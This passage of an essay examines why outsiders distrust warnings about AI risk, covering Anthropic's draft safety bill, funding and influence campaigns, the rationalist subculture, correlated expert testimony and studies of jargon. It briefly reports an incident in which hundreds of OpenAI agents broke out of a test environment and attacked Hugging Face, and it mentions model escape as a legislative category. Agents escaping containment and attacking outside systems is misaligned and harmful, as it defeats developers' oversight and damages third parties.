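The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that this would exclude harms such as AI-powered fraud. Calvin thought passing the bill would leave people less protected against catastrophe than they already were. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote his state's AI safety law, compared the draft with Anthropic's framework. In June the company had said Congress should override state law only if the federal rules were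 at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Bores thought the draft was weaker than the framework but overrode state law anyway.

Bullock was kinder, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading AI companies had offered. He liked its provisions on evaluators' access to information, but found it weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan compromise bill introduced in the House that summer. He also suggested a reason for this other than profit. A company that distrusts the president may not want to give the government broad powers to shut down models. Anthropic had grounds for distrust. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

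Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the damage threshold came from existing California law and that the company would reconsider it. He also promised to revise the wording on state law. Mowshowitz quotes and rebuts him at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He welcomes one provision, which lets a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally and would have been politically impossible earlier, but overall he thinks Anthropic put its business interests ahead of safety.

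If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic was shaping the law in its own interest, but not in the way Sacks described. Sacks accused it of using fear to obtain heavy regulation, but the draft asked for lighter regulation than people with no AI company to protect wanted. Sacks still objected to the draft. According to a Russian news report, *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026), he said that its definition of an advanced model would catch much of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups. His objection is fair if the draft's threshold is lower than the framework's.

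The capture charge is hard to reconcile with the opposition of Google, OpenAI and Meta to California's Senate Bill 1047, an early attempt at binding safety rules. If such rules mainly hurt small rivals, these companies passed up a considerable advantage. The charge fits charities even less well, since a treaty to pause AI would leave no market to capture. People inside the movement still use the term against each other. Elmore calls what Mowshowitz does "the definition of regulatory capture", even though he wants stricter rules than Anthropic does, and she calls people who join Anthropic sellouts.

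### Distraction from present harms

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a charity, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Leading AI scientists and the heads of several AI companies signed it. The following month the journal Nature ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public discusses risk, quotes the editors' conclusion that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are not constructive. The House of Lords later concluded, more mildly, that fears of the apocalypse were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports this view, along with a complaint from the global South that rich countries worry about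 future suffering while ignoring existing suffering.

Hanna and Bender went further and argued that the distraction suits technology companies. An executive whose products spread misinformation or discriminate against job applicants might plausibly prefer to discuss something else, but that motive makes little sense for a professor who signed the statement and has no product to sell. Even a sincere warning could draw attention away from other problems, though, so the charge of distraction doesn't depend on a bad motive.

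Whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms is partly an empirical question. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style consistent across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

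The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not make people think it was less capable of causing immediate harms. Ratings for immediate harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by less in the third, where the rise may have been due to chance. In every group of the third experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

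One result pointed towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers had corrected for the large number of tests (p = 0.051). In the third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, well within the range of chance. The researchers concluded that there was no consistent evidence of distraction. They are unlikely to have hoped for this result out of sympathy with the warnings, since Hoes announced it on social media as a finding about "sci-fi doom", a phrase that *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* complains about.

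The experiments are good evidence that members of the public can worry about more than one AI harm at a time. They are weaker evidence about legislators and funders. A survey respondent can rate every harm nine out of ten without giving anything up, but a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on extinction cannot spend it on deepfakes. Five headlines are also far less exposure than years of news coverage. The Lords' concern was about policymakers, so the experiments do little to address it.

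### Donors and the people they pay

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding a network of AI advisers in Washington, including some in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that these advisers would lead policymakers to prioritize the risk of extinction over other problems, and would help AI companies with ties to the same donors. This criticism is directed at charity staff, fellows and grant-funded researchers, whose financial interest is in keeping their salaries rather than promoting a product.

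Major donors to AI safety work do have ties to the technology industry. Open Philanthropy's money came largely from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and another major donor, Jaan Tallinn, helped develop Skype. Yáñez-Richards reports that donors from the effective altruism movement also financed the founding of Anthropic. A donor can therefore support charities that benefit from fear of AI while holding a financial interest in an AI company with a reputation for caution.

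A 2026 version of this charge concerns protest. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* describes Irreplaceable, a group recruiting student leaders for walkouts at more than 100 colleges. The group presented itself as a grassroots movement while paying organisers $2,000 a week, and did not disclose its donors. One of its strategists also worked for the Center for AI Safety.

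Payment is weak evidence of insincerity, because funders tend to choose people who already agree with them. The money would go to worried people even if it had not made anyone worried. It could still distort the field if researchers who begin to doubt the danger leave those doubts out of their grant applications. Another difficulty for the financial half of the charge is that Irreplaceable calls for governments to pause AI and put it under public control, which would be a disaster for anyone with money in Anthropic. The complaint about secrecy is stronger, because students who join a walkout could reasonably want to know who is paying for it.

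In September 2026 the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who makes popular science videos, said that a lobbying firm had offered her a large fee to tell viewers that AI would destroy humanity. The firm would not name its client. According to Huxiu, the script was already written and specified how frightened she should look. She declined the offer. This is only one person's story, and nobody has traced the money, but it is what people who distrust the warnings would expect.

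### Who pays for the suspicion

In October 2026 Mowshowitz questioned the motives of the accusers. He described a "preference cascade", in which people who had kept their fears about AI to themselves were speaking up as they saw others do so. In his view, the main strategy for stopping it was personal attacks on anyone connected with AI safety, especially effective altruists. He made the claim in one short paragraph and did not say who was directing the strategy.

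He was right about attacks from the US government. Nolan and Forlini report that in mid-September the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and a senior Pentagon official called the movement's ideology "dangerous". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an administration casting effective altruists as the enemy. Yáñez-Richards reports that a White House memo called the movement "globalist" and sectarian. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported an effort to make Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, the face of "doomerism". Nolan and Forlini attribute the hostility to fears of falling behind China and of a stock market crash, and they note that public worry about AI seems to have grown since the hostility began.

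The AI industry's largest campaign group, Leading the Future, is a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections. It had raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. These donors stand to lose a lot from strict regulation, so they have a reason to want the public to distrust people who call for it.

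But most of their known advertising was about something else. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that Leading the Future planned to talk about the economy and immigration, and in some cases not to mention AI. A sister organisation, Build American AI, spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements asking people to help America "beat China", according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement*. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* reports that marketing agencies working for Build American AI offered influencers $5,000 a video for a similar message about China. OpenAI denied any corporate connection to either group.

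The personal attacks appear in less visible places. *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, by Lorenz and Johnston, links the industry network to an X account called "Doomers are dumb". The account appeared ten days after Build American AI filed its founding papers, and in October 2025 it switched from generic jokes to constant posts about AI. A supposed AI sceptic called "Jonathan Doomer", with whom it regularly argued, began posting about AI on the same day.

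Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* traced tracking links from more than 80 influencers to a marketing company called Urban Legend. At least two dozen of the company's campaigns concerned AI, and most of the posts disclosed no payment. Some promoted attacks on "AI doomers", but the most common themes were chip sales to China and the claim that Anthropic and OpenAI were "woke". Only three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI. The Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic, itself campaigns against AI companies, and it infers the payments from the links and Urban Legend's terms for creators.

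Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. Because there is a limit to what anyone can check, it is unclear whether any of that money paid for attacks on people's motives.

The people who warn about AI have money too. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores in his Democratic primary for Congress, the biggest contest of the 2026 campaign. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First, a rival network that supports stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million in his favour, and that he lost. Half of the $80 million that Public First's parent group raised came from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred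 the use of its donations on elections, but Amodei personally gave $1 million. To a voter who followed the race, it would have looked as if two groups of AI millionaires were trying to buy a seat in Congress.

Not everyone who questions the motives of AI safety researchers has money at stake. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, from October 2026, the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of personal attacks, which Pinker denies. Pinker, an academic, has argued against predictions of superintelligence for years. Nature's editors and Hanna and Bender published their criticisms two years before Leading the Future launched in August 2025, so the industry's campaigns may have spread the suspicion but cannot have started it.

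## The view that a closed subculture shapes the warnings

A listener can doubt a warning about AI because it comes from a closed subculture, even if the person giving it knows the argument thoroughly and has nothing to sell. People who read the same essays, share houses and work for one another's charities can talk each other into strange beliefs and hold them sincerely.

Josh Marshall, the founder of the American political news site Talking Points Memo, voiced this suspicion publicly in the autumn of 2026. He told readers that he had no expertise in AI and was looking for voices he could trust. He kept finding effective altruists, rationalists and longtermists, both among the people building AI and among those warning about it. The researcher whose resignation from Anthropic had set off that month's panic had also spent his formative years in London's rationalist scene. Marshall thought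 the popular versions of these people's ideas were absurd, and wrote that their prominence gave him "a lot of pause". In a later Talking Points Memo post, he called them the "REL nexus" because he knew of no better term.

But he also wrote that nobody can conclude from the absurdity of these ideas that AI is fine. His suspicion makes the warnings somewhat less authoritative, but it does not settle whether AI is dangerous. Other writers who share his suspicion have been less careful about this distinction.

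### One word for seven ideologies

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist, gave the suspicion a history in a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday. Their word for the subculture is TESCREAL, which stands for:

- transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to enhance themselves, for instance to live indefinitely
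- extropianism, which looks forward to settling space and to many kinds of "posthuman" mind
- singularitarianism, the belief that humans will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon
- cosmism, which in its modern form is nearly the same as extropianism
- rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism

According to Jaiswal's summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres used the writings of leading figures, press investigations into projects and funding, and histories of eugenics. They argue that the push to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could do any intellectual task, grew out of the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, whom Globaia, a group that has charted the paper's claims, connects to both the British Eugenics Society and transhumanism, a word that dates from 1957. They also say the seven ideologies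 are still connected through shared members, billionaire donors, and a preoccupation with IQ that Gebru and Torres trace back to the first eugenicists.

Gebru and Torres argue that warnings of an AI apocalypse and promises of an AI paradise rest on the same beliefs. An executive who promises that superintelligence will cure every disease and a researcher who expects it to kill everyone agree that it is coming and that everything depends on it. Gebru and Torres think this agreement suits the companies. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, accuses the builders of using the language of safety to avoid accountability. In their paper, Gebru and Torres propose building testable systems with a defined purpose instead of trying to build a machine that does everything.

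The movement's intellectual ancestry is weak evidence on its own. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical concept of correlation, and people don't distrust correlation because of him. If discriminatory attitudes are common in the movement today, critics can show it from what its members say and do. The paper offers some evidence of this kind, including members' support for Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and intelligence.

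Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to the movement, concedes more to the paper than one might expect. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, compares the idea to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. In the same way, Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both assume that human minds are nothing special and that the future will soon get very strange. A newcomer to their quarrel needs to know this. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held all of them, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman. (The paper does allow that not everyone working towards general AI shares these views.)

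The label is also hard to use as an explanation for the warnings, because it covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, and Andreessen, who thinks that anyone who delays it is responsible for deaths. A shared creed may explain why both find AI so important, but not why only one of them is frightened. People who detest the ideology can also reach much the same policy as Yudkowsky. Torres does, and supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, although Torres is a former longtermist and so did not start from outside the ideology.

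The case for worrying about AI depends less on longtermism than longtermism's critics suppose. If AI had a 10% chance of killing everybody alive, the expected loss would be 800 million people, which is enough to alarm someone who cares nothing for future generations. If the chance were one in a million, the expected loss would be 8,000 people, and the argument would have to rest mostly on the trillions who might live later. People who worry about AI, Brennan points out, generally expect the danger soon and do not think it is tiny, so their disagreement with Torres is mostly about facts.

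### Prophets and engineers

The comparison of the rationalists to a religion is older and catchier than the acronym. In his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, the journalist and astrophysicist Adam Becker treats Silicon Valley's dreams of superintelligence and space travel as a promise of salvation through technology. Cade Metz of the New York Times, whom many rationalists already distrusted over his coverage of the blog Slate Star Codex, made a similar argument that August.

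People understandably compare the rationalists to a religion, because the movement has a founder, a long text that newcomers are supposed to read, and a predicted end of the world that believers may be able to prevent. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, the software engineer Duncan (2026) extends the comparison to his chapter titles, which include "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles", so the table of contents already presents his conclusion. But the same headings could also be used for a history of psychoanalysis or of Apple, so they don't show that the movement is a religion.

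Zack Davis, who has been in the community since before LessWrong existed, wrote to Metz to dispute the comparison and published the exchange on the forum. In *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, Davis admits that he had the same thought at 17, when he wrote in his diary that dreams of a technological utopia were a lot like stories of salvation. His main argument against it is that Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the "singularity", a coming moment when machine intelligence transforms everything, fits the part of a techno-prophet much better than Yudkowsky. Kurzweil promised immortality and nanotechnology, yet Yudkowsky was the one who gathered a lasting community. Davis thinks this is because Yudkowsky's essays on probability and evidence made sense to people who already knew science.

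This explains why engineers listened, but it doesn't show that what they heard was true, since a religion that appealed to engineers would presumably also sound like engineering. Davis is more convincing about what members think they are doing. They put AI in the same category as asteroid strikes and global warming, and they mean the danger literally. They also think a belief shouldn't be judged by the kind of story it resembles, since a real catastrophe could look like a myth too.

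Michael Vassar, who once ran the organisation now called MIRI, was more cynical in a later conversation with Metz and Davis. He thought Kurzweil's predictions had sounded ridiculous and then come true, while Yudkowsky had become better known without a comparable record. Vassar, a founder of the community, conceded a point to its critics by guessing that apocalyptic warnings attract more attention than correct predictions do.

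Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) treats fear of AI as the latest case of a pattern in Western culture generally. Nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming were each expected to end civilisation. The article finds no popular fear of this sort in the early Industrial Revolution. Even after 1860, when trains and electric light were changing daily life, it finds only a worry among intellectuals that coal would run out. It concludes that rapid technical change alone does not produce these fears.

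The history fits another explanation equally well: people may have begun to fear the destruction of civilisation when it became possible. Nobody had the technology to do it in 1860, but two governments did by the 1950s. The run of failed predictions is also less reassuring than it seems, because if one had come true, no magazines would be left to record it. Palladium itself says that each prediction needs its own evaluation.

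The magazine separates these fears from older Christian movements that expected the Last Judgment, because those believers looked forward to a permanent utopia and the modern ones expect only ruin. AI fits that division badly, since many people who fear it also believe that a well-designed superintelligence would solve most human problems. The religious comparison is therefore stronger for AI than for nuclear winter. A listener may reasonably suspect wishful thinking in anyone who expects to live through the most important moment in history, whether that person promises utopia or fears ruin. That suspicion is a reason to check the person's argument more carefully.

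### The basilisk, the group houses and the violence

People who go further and call the rationalists a cult usually have particular stories in mind. The most famous began in July 2010, when a LessWrong user called Roko posted a thought experiment. He imagined a mostly benevolent future superintelligence that wanted to have been created as early as possible. It might punish everyone who had known it was possible but had not helped to build it, because people who foresaw the punishment would then help. On this reasoning, just hearing the idea puts a person in danger, so it became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical monster that kills with a look.

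The argument has an obvious flaw, because once the AI exists, punishing people can't change whether they helped. Roko relied on decision theories, much discussed on the forum, in which an agent may carry out a threat because others could have predicted that it would. Even under those theories, there is no reason to threaten a person who ignores such threats.

Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for years, which made it far more famous than a rebuttal would have. He later said that he had not accepted the argument, but was angry that someone would publish an idea that would harm its readers if it worked. Outsiders heard about a hell, a forbidden text and a leader who suppressed it. They had good reason to criticise a forum devoted to free inquiry for banning a topic. But the basilisk has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, since no step in the argument from chatbots to extinction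 depends on it.

Journalists also often mention that some rationalists in the San Francisco Bay Area live in group houses, practise polyamory (openly having several partners) and take psychedelics. Only the group living has anything to do with AI, and only a little, because people who share a home, an employer and a circle of friends hear the same arguments every day and may lose a good deal if they stop agreeing, as they would in a monastery or on an army base.

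The violence linked to the "Zizians" is more serious, and claims about it need more care. The Zizians were a small circle around a blogger who wrote under the name Ziz and had turned against the main rationalist organisations. American prosecutors have charged several people associated with the circle over violent deaths between 2022 and 2025. These charges are allegations, and even a conviction would establish only what one defendant did, not whether ideas from LessWrong had led to it.

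The suspects in these crimes knew one another, so their alleged crimes are closer to one piece of evidence against the rationalists than to several, though critics sometimes count each one separately. But the small size of the circle does not clear the rationalists. A dozen people would be about 0.4% of those who answered LessWrong's 2016 survey, but murder is so rare that even a few killers among a few thousand people would be well above the normal rate.

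Brennan points out that every large movement contains people who do evil things, and gives the example of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who committed an enormous fraud that other effective altruists condemned. Brennan also sees why this movement might carry a particular risk. Moral philosophers often discuss repugnant thought experiments without acting on the conclusions, but rationalists and effective altruists act on some of them. Most stop well before an argument tells them to do something terrible, which they call "getting off the crazy train", but few can explain why they stopped where they did. Without an agreed stopping point, a few members could plausibly follow an argument all the way to doing something terrible.

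In April 2026 an attack on Sam Altman's house gave hostile writers another example. The Blaze's *The doomer delusion* (2026) claims that the movement will end up calling for airstrikes on data centres, and likens this to "a Molotov through Sam Altman's window". Yudkowsky has supported a hypothetical treaty that would allow military strikes on countries that build forbidden AI. Even if that treaty is reckless, as Torres thinks, governments enforcing an agreement are different from somebody attacking a man's home, and the column's comparison works only if readers miss that difference. A court's findings about the attack will not show what thousands of other people who worry about AI believe or would do.

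### A hundred witnesses who read the same essays

In a 2026 New York Times column, Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, made an argument that does not depend on the rationalists being a cult. The Catalan newspaper Ara republished the column, and Ara's *Will AI lead us to extinction* (2026) sets out the links between rationalists and AI companies. Yudkowsky introduced two founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, their first major investor. Greg Brockman of OpenAI reportedly led a weekly reading group on Yudkowsky's writings. The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI partly because they thought it was neglecting alignment, a concern that had come from the rationalists. In September 2026, Newport also called the Anthropic staff's talk of extinction "deranged" on his blog.

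Newport infers that Altman or Amodei can talk about AI in frightening terms without having seen any frightening new evidence. Rationalists have long assumed that AI will advance quickly and transform everything, and people who spent time among them picked up the habit. Because these warnings are constant, listeners can't use them to tell when a new danger has appeared.

This account of Altman is only partly convincing. His warnings have come and gone since 2015, and a constant habit does not explain why he stopped and started. More generally, a change in what someone says can be informative even when their usual tone is not. The argument is much more convincing when applied to the number of people who warn. If a hundred AI safety researchers who sign a statement all learned to think about AI from the same essays, a mistake in those essays could have misled all of them. A newspaper reader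 may still feel that a hundred experts have looked into the matter and agreed.

Statistics offers a way to say how much this matters. Suppose that each of *n* witnesses estimates how dangerous AI is, and that their errors have the same variance, σ², a measure of how widely they scatter. If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has a variance of only σ²/*n*, because mistakes in one direction tend to cancel mistakes in the other. Shared mistakes don't cancel. If any two witnesses' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

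σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

Now ask how many independent witnesses would give an average just as reliable. Setting this expression equal to σ²/*m* and solving for *m* gives

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the accounts of 100 witnesses have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, they are worth about as much as the accounts of 2 independent witnesses, since 100/(1 + 99 × 0.5) is about 2. Pollsters make the same correction when they interview several people in one neighbourhood.

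| Correlation between errors | What 100 witnesses are worth | What 1,000 witnesses are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Adding more witnesses from the same circle soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of them can be worth more than two independent ones. A listener who starts out thinking a catastrophe is 5% likely, and who would double the odds for each independent witness, should end up at about 17% after hearing a hundred of these correlated witnesses, but at 98% after hearing ten independent ones.

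The figure of 0.5 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation and it is hard to see how anyone could before knowing who is right. It also describes the correlation between researchers' errors, not between their opinions. Astronomers agree almost perfectly about the date of the next eclipse because they have all worked it out correctly, so they still count as more than one witness. Agreement among AI safety researchers is suspicious only if they would have agreed even if they were wrong.

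Two witnesses also still provide some evidence. Newport's point should make a listener less impressed by a long list of names, but it gives no reason to think AI is safer than the listener thought before seeing the list. It also applies only to people who take the researchers' word for it, since someone who checks each step of the argument doesn't need to know how many people agree with it.

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport also criticizes the argument itself. He writes that almost all rationalists, if pushed, fall back on one idea: an AI slightly smarter than people will build a smarter one, which will build a smarter one still. He considers this a trick to avoid explaining how anyone would build the first machine. If everyone's confidence does rest on that idea, their errors are highly correlated. But the written versions of the case rely on it less than he suggests.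 Neither Carlsmith's six premises nor the six-step version given earlier includes self-improving AI. Newport also wrote that nobody knew how to make an AI anywhere near capable of building advanced computer systems by itself. That objection was stronger before programmers began handing most of their work to AI agents, though writing code under supervision is still some way from designing a better AI alone.

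### Finding more independent witnesses

The correlation would be lower among people who became worried by different routes. In *The Left Is Right About AI*, for example, a senior editor at the right-wing magazine The American Conservative reluctantly admits that he agrees with Ezra Klein, a liberal columnist he usually attacks. The editor has no obvious connection to Berkeley's group houses, and his own political side was turning against such fears as he wrote. He was worried because hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

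He isn't a fully independent witness, since he quotes Klein's podcast, and Klein may well have been listening to AI safety researchers. He also supports only part of their claim. He fears that unreliable agents will damage the digital systems on which everything else runs, which would be far less severe than the death of everyone on Earth. Still, by the arithmetic above, two or three people like him could add as much evidence as another thousand signatures from the Bay Area.

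The incident he cites matters more than his opinion of it. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, so the first report came from a victim with no stake in the theory. Newport and the editor draw opposite conclusions about what the agents' behaviour means, but either can look into the event itself, and Yudkowsky's essays could not have affected what the server logs recorded.

Disagreement inside the community is another sign that members can think for themselves. Davis lists several members who doubt that catastrophe is close. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, expected language models to stall and a more brain-like design to overtake them. Jessica Taylor, formerly of MIRI, argued in 2019 that people had an incentive to invent reasons for expecting powerful AI soon, because that expectation made their own projects look important. But these members disagree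 mainly about when dangerous AI will arrive. They agree much more about whether it would be dangerous, so a listener should expect their views on that question to be more correlated.

Yudkowsky does not fit Newport's picture of someone repeating what his circle believes. By Newport's own account, he started among the Extropians, who thought superintelligence would bring a golden age, and he once posted that he thought he could save the world. He then concluded that his friends were wrong about the danger. That makes him a more credible witness than someone who became worried after joining a worried community, but it does little to show that the people who learned of the danger from him judged it independently.

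Some of those people were uneasy about AI before they read his work, as the Finnish data scientist found when she asked her friends. The community did not create their belief, but their errors could still be correlated if the temperament that drew them to the forum also makes disaster stories seem plausible to them.

### The weirdo argument

Jesse Singal, an American journalist, thinks that much of this criticism is just stereotyping. He calls it "the Weirdo Argument" in *Will AI Kill You?*, first published in The Dispatch in September 2026. The argument is that nobody needs to take the people worried about AI seriously because many of them are odd. Singal acknowledges the oddness, mentioning the polyamory and the sex parties, and adds that rationalists tend to be long-winded. He also discloses that he may be biased because he defends effective altruism, donates to it and knows people in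 these circles.

Singal criticizes Newport's column, which contrasts the rationalists with calmer voices in China and with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Newport uses these examples to show how people talk about AI when rationalists haven't influenced them, but Huang and the Chinese government both have other reasons to sound relaxed. Singal is baffled that anyone would defer to the Chinese Communist Party on such a question. Huang may have more to lose from a public panic about AI than anyone alive, since his company sells the chips. A critic who discounts the rationalists because of their background should also discount Huang because of his business.

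Singal doesn't really answer Newport's argument about evidence, however. He has some excuse for hearing only the insult, because Newport mixes the argument with colourful material about psychedelics and shared houses and calls the AI executives "eccentric". But the argument doesn't depend on the researchers being odd. If the hundred researchers were golfers in stable marriages who had all learned about AI from one textbook, nobody would call them weird, but their agreement would be just as weak as evidence. It would be very hard to dismiss a hundred eccentrics who had never met and had each reached the same conclusion from different evidence. It is a fallacy to conclude that a claim is false because odd people believe it, but it is sound to give less weight to agreement among people who share a source.

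Critics can have a career interest in their position, as well as a commercial one such as selling chips. Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, announced plans for an "anti-TESCREAL institute" and asked for funders, so Torres may soon depend on donors who want to hear that the ideology is dangerous. Such funding would not be a reason to think Torres insincere, just as a grant is not a reason to think an AI safety researcher insincere.

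The critics also read one another. Newport's column relies on Becker for part of its account of Yudkowsky's youth, and in late September 2026 Becker interviewed Newport on his podcast, Dreaming Against The Machine, in an episode titled *The Myth of AI Doom, with Cal Newport* (2026). They may both be right, but a listener who discounts agreement among Yudkowsky's readers because their views aren't independent should discount agreement between Newport and Becker for the same reason.

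## Does unfamiliar language itself cause distrust?

Missing steps in the reasoning and unfamiliar vocabulary are the easiest of the three explanations for outsiders' suspicion to test in a laboratory. A psychologist can randomly assign participants to read either a paragraph full of jargon or a plain one, but can't randomly assign them shares in an AI company or ten years of living in a Berkeley group house.

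### How speakers misjudge listeners

For her 1990 psychology dissertation at Stanford, Elizabeth Newton had people tap the rhythm of a famous song on a table while a listener tried to name it. The tappers expected listeners to name about half the songs. According to *Tappers and Listeners*, a retelling for preachers by The Pastor's Workshop, listeners named three of 120 (2.5%). Tappers hear the melody in their heads and find it hard to imagine hearing only knocks. Most people know the dissertation from retellings, and it is an extreme case because tapping removes the melody, which is most of what people recognise in a song.

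The economists Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber named the effect in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989), using a term Robin Hogarth had suggested. They first asked 51 business students to predict the 1980 earnings of eight companies from reports that stopped at 1979. They then gave other students the same reports with the 1980 earnings added, and paid them for correctly guessing the first group's predictions.

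An ideal guesser would ignore the real earnings, because the first group had never seen them. Camerer and colleagues measured how far people fell short of this with a weight, *w*:

guess = *w* × (actual earnings) + (1 − *w*) × (first group's prediction)

Someone with *w* = 0 sets the extra knowledge aside completely, and someone with *w* = 1 assumes everybody has it. If the first group predicted earnings of $3.40 a share and the company earned $3.60, a student with *w* = 0.5 would guess that the first group predicted $3.50.

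When students who knew the real earnings worked alone, their guesses of the first group's predictions were biased towards the real earnings. Telling some of them the right answer after each company did not reduce the bias, though only 13 students got this feedback and 19 did not. Students who traded with one another, in assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions, showed about half as much bias. Another 31 students, who did not know the real earnings, guessed the first group's predictions without any consistent error, so knowing the earnings caused the bias.

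These students had to set aside only one extra number, and they knew the first group lacked it. An AI safety researcher has to set aside years of reading and may no longer remember which ideas once seemed strange, so the effect could well be larger. But guessing a forecast is very different from explaining an argument, and neither experiment shows what listeners think of a speaker who overestimates their knowledge.

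### How readers react to jargon

In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (2019), Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues gave 650 Americans from an online panel three short paragraphs to read, on self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. About half read versions with ten technical terms per paragraph, and the rest read plain versions. For example, one group read that a surgical robot worked through "motion scaling and tremor reduction", while the other read that its programming made its movements more precise and less shaky (Ohio State University, *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics*, 2020).

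Participants rated how easy the reading was on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.57 with jargon and 5.27 without, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of experiment. They also completed a scale of "motivated resistance to persuasion", which included statements that the messages were not very credible and that they were meant to pressure the reader to think a certain way. People who found the reading harder scored higher on this scale.

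Jargon raised resistance by about 0.2 points out of seven by making the text harder to read. That added resistance had smaller effects on attitudes, raising the perceived risk of the technologies by 0.11 points and lowering support for them by 0.08. Random assignment supports only the first link, from jargon to harder reading. As Bullock and colleagues acknowledge, they measured everything else in the same sitting, so people who already disliked surgical robots may have found the paragraph about them harder to read.

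Half the participants could hover over underlined terms to see definitions, which used the same words as the plain version, but they rated the text about as easy to read as the others did (p = 0.54). This is limited evidence against glossaries, because participants had to choose to look at the definitions and the researchers did not measure comprehension. In one analysis, participants with access to definitions supported the technologies slightly more, by 0.22 points.

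Hillary Shulman, one of the researchers, led a second paper, *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*. It found that readers of the jargon versions were less interested in science and felt less informed about it and less qualified to discuss it. Both papers report on the same 650 people, so they amount to one experiment with two sets of questions.

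The researchers offer two explanations for this. In the first, people notice that reading takes effort, dislike the feeling and conclude that something is wrong with the text, rather than that the words are new to them. In the second, readers take the words as a sign that the text is meant for someone else. Shulman told the university that difficult words signal to people "that they don't belong", and that a definition comes too late to change that.

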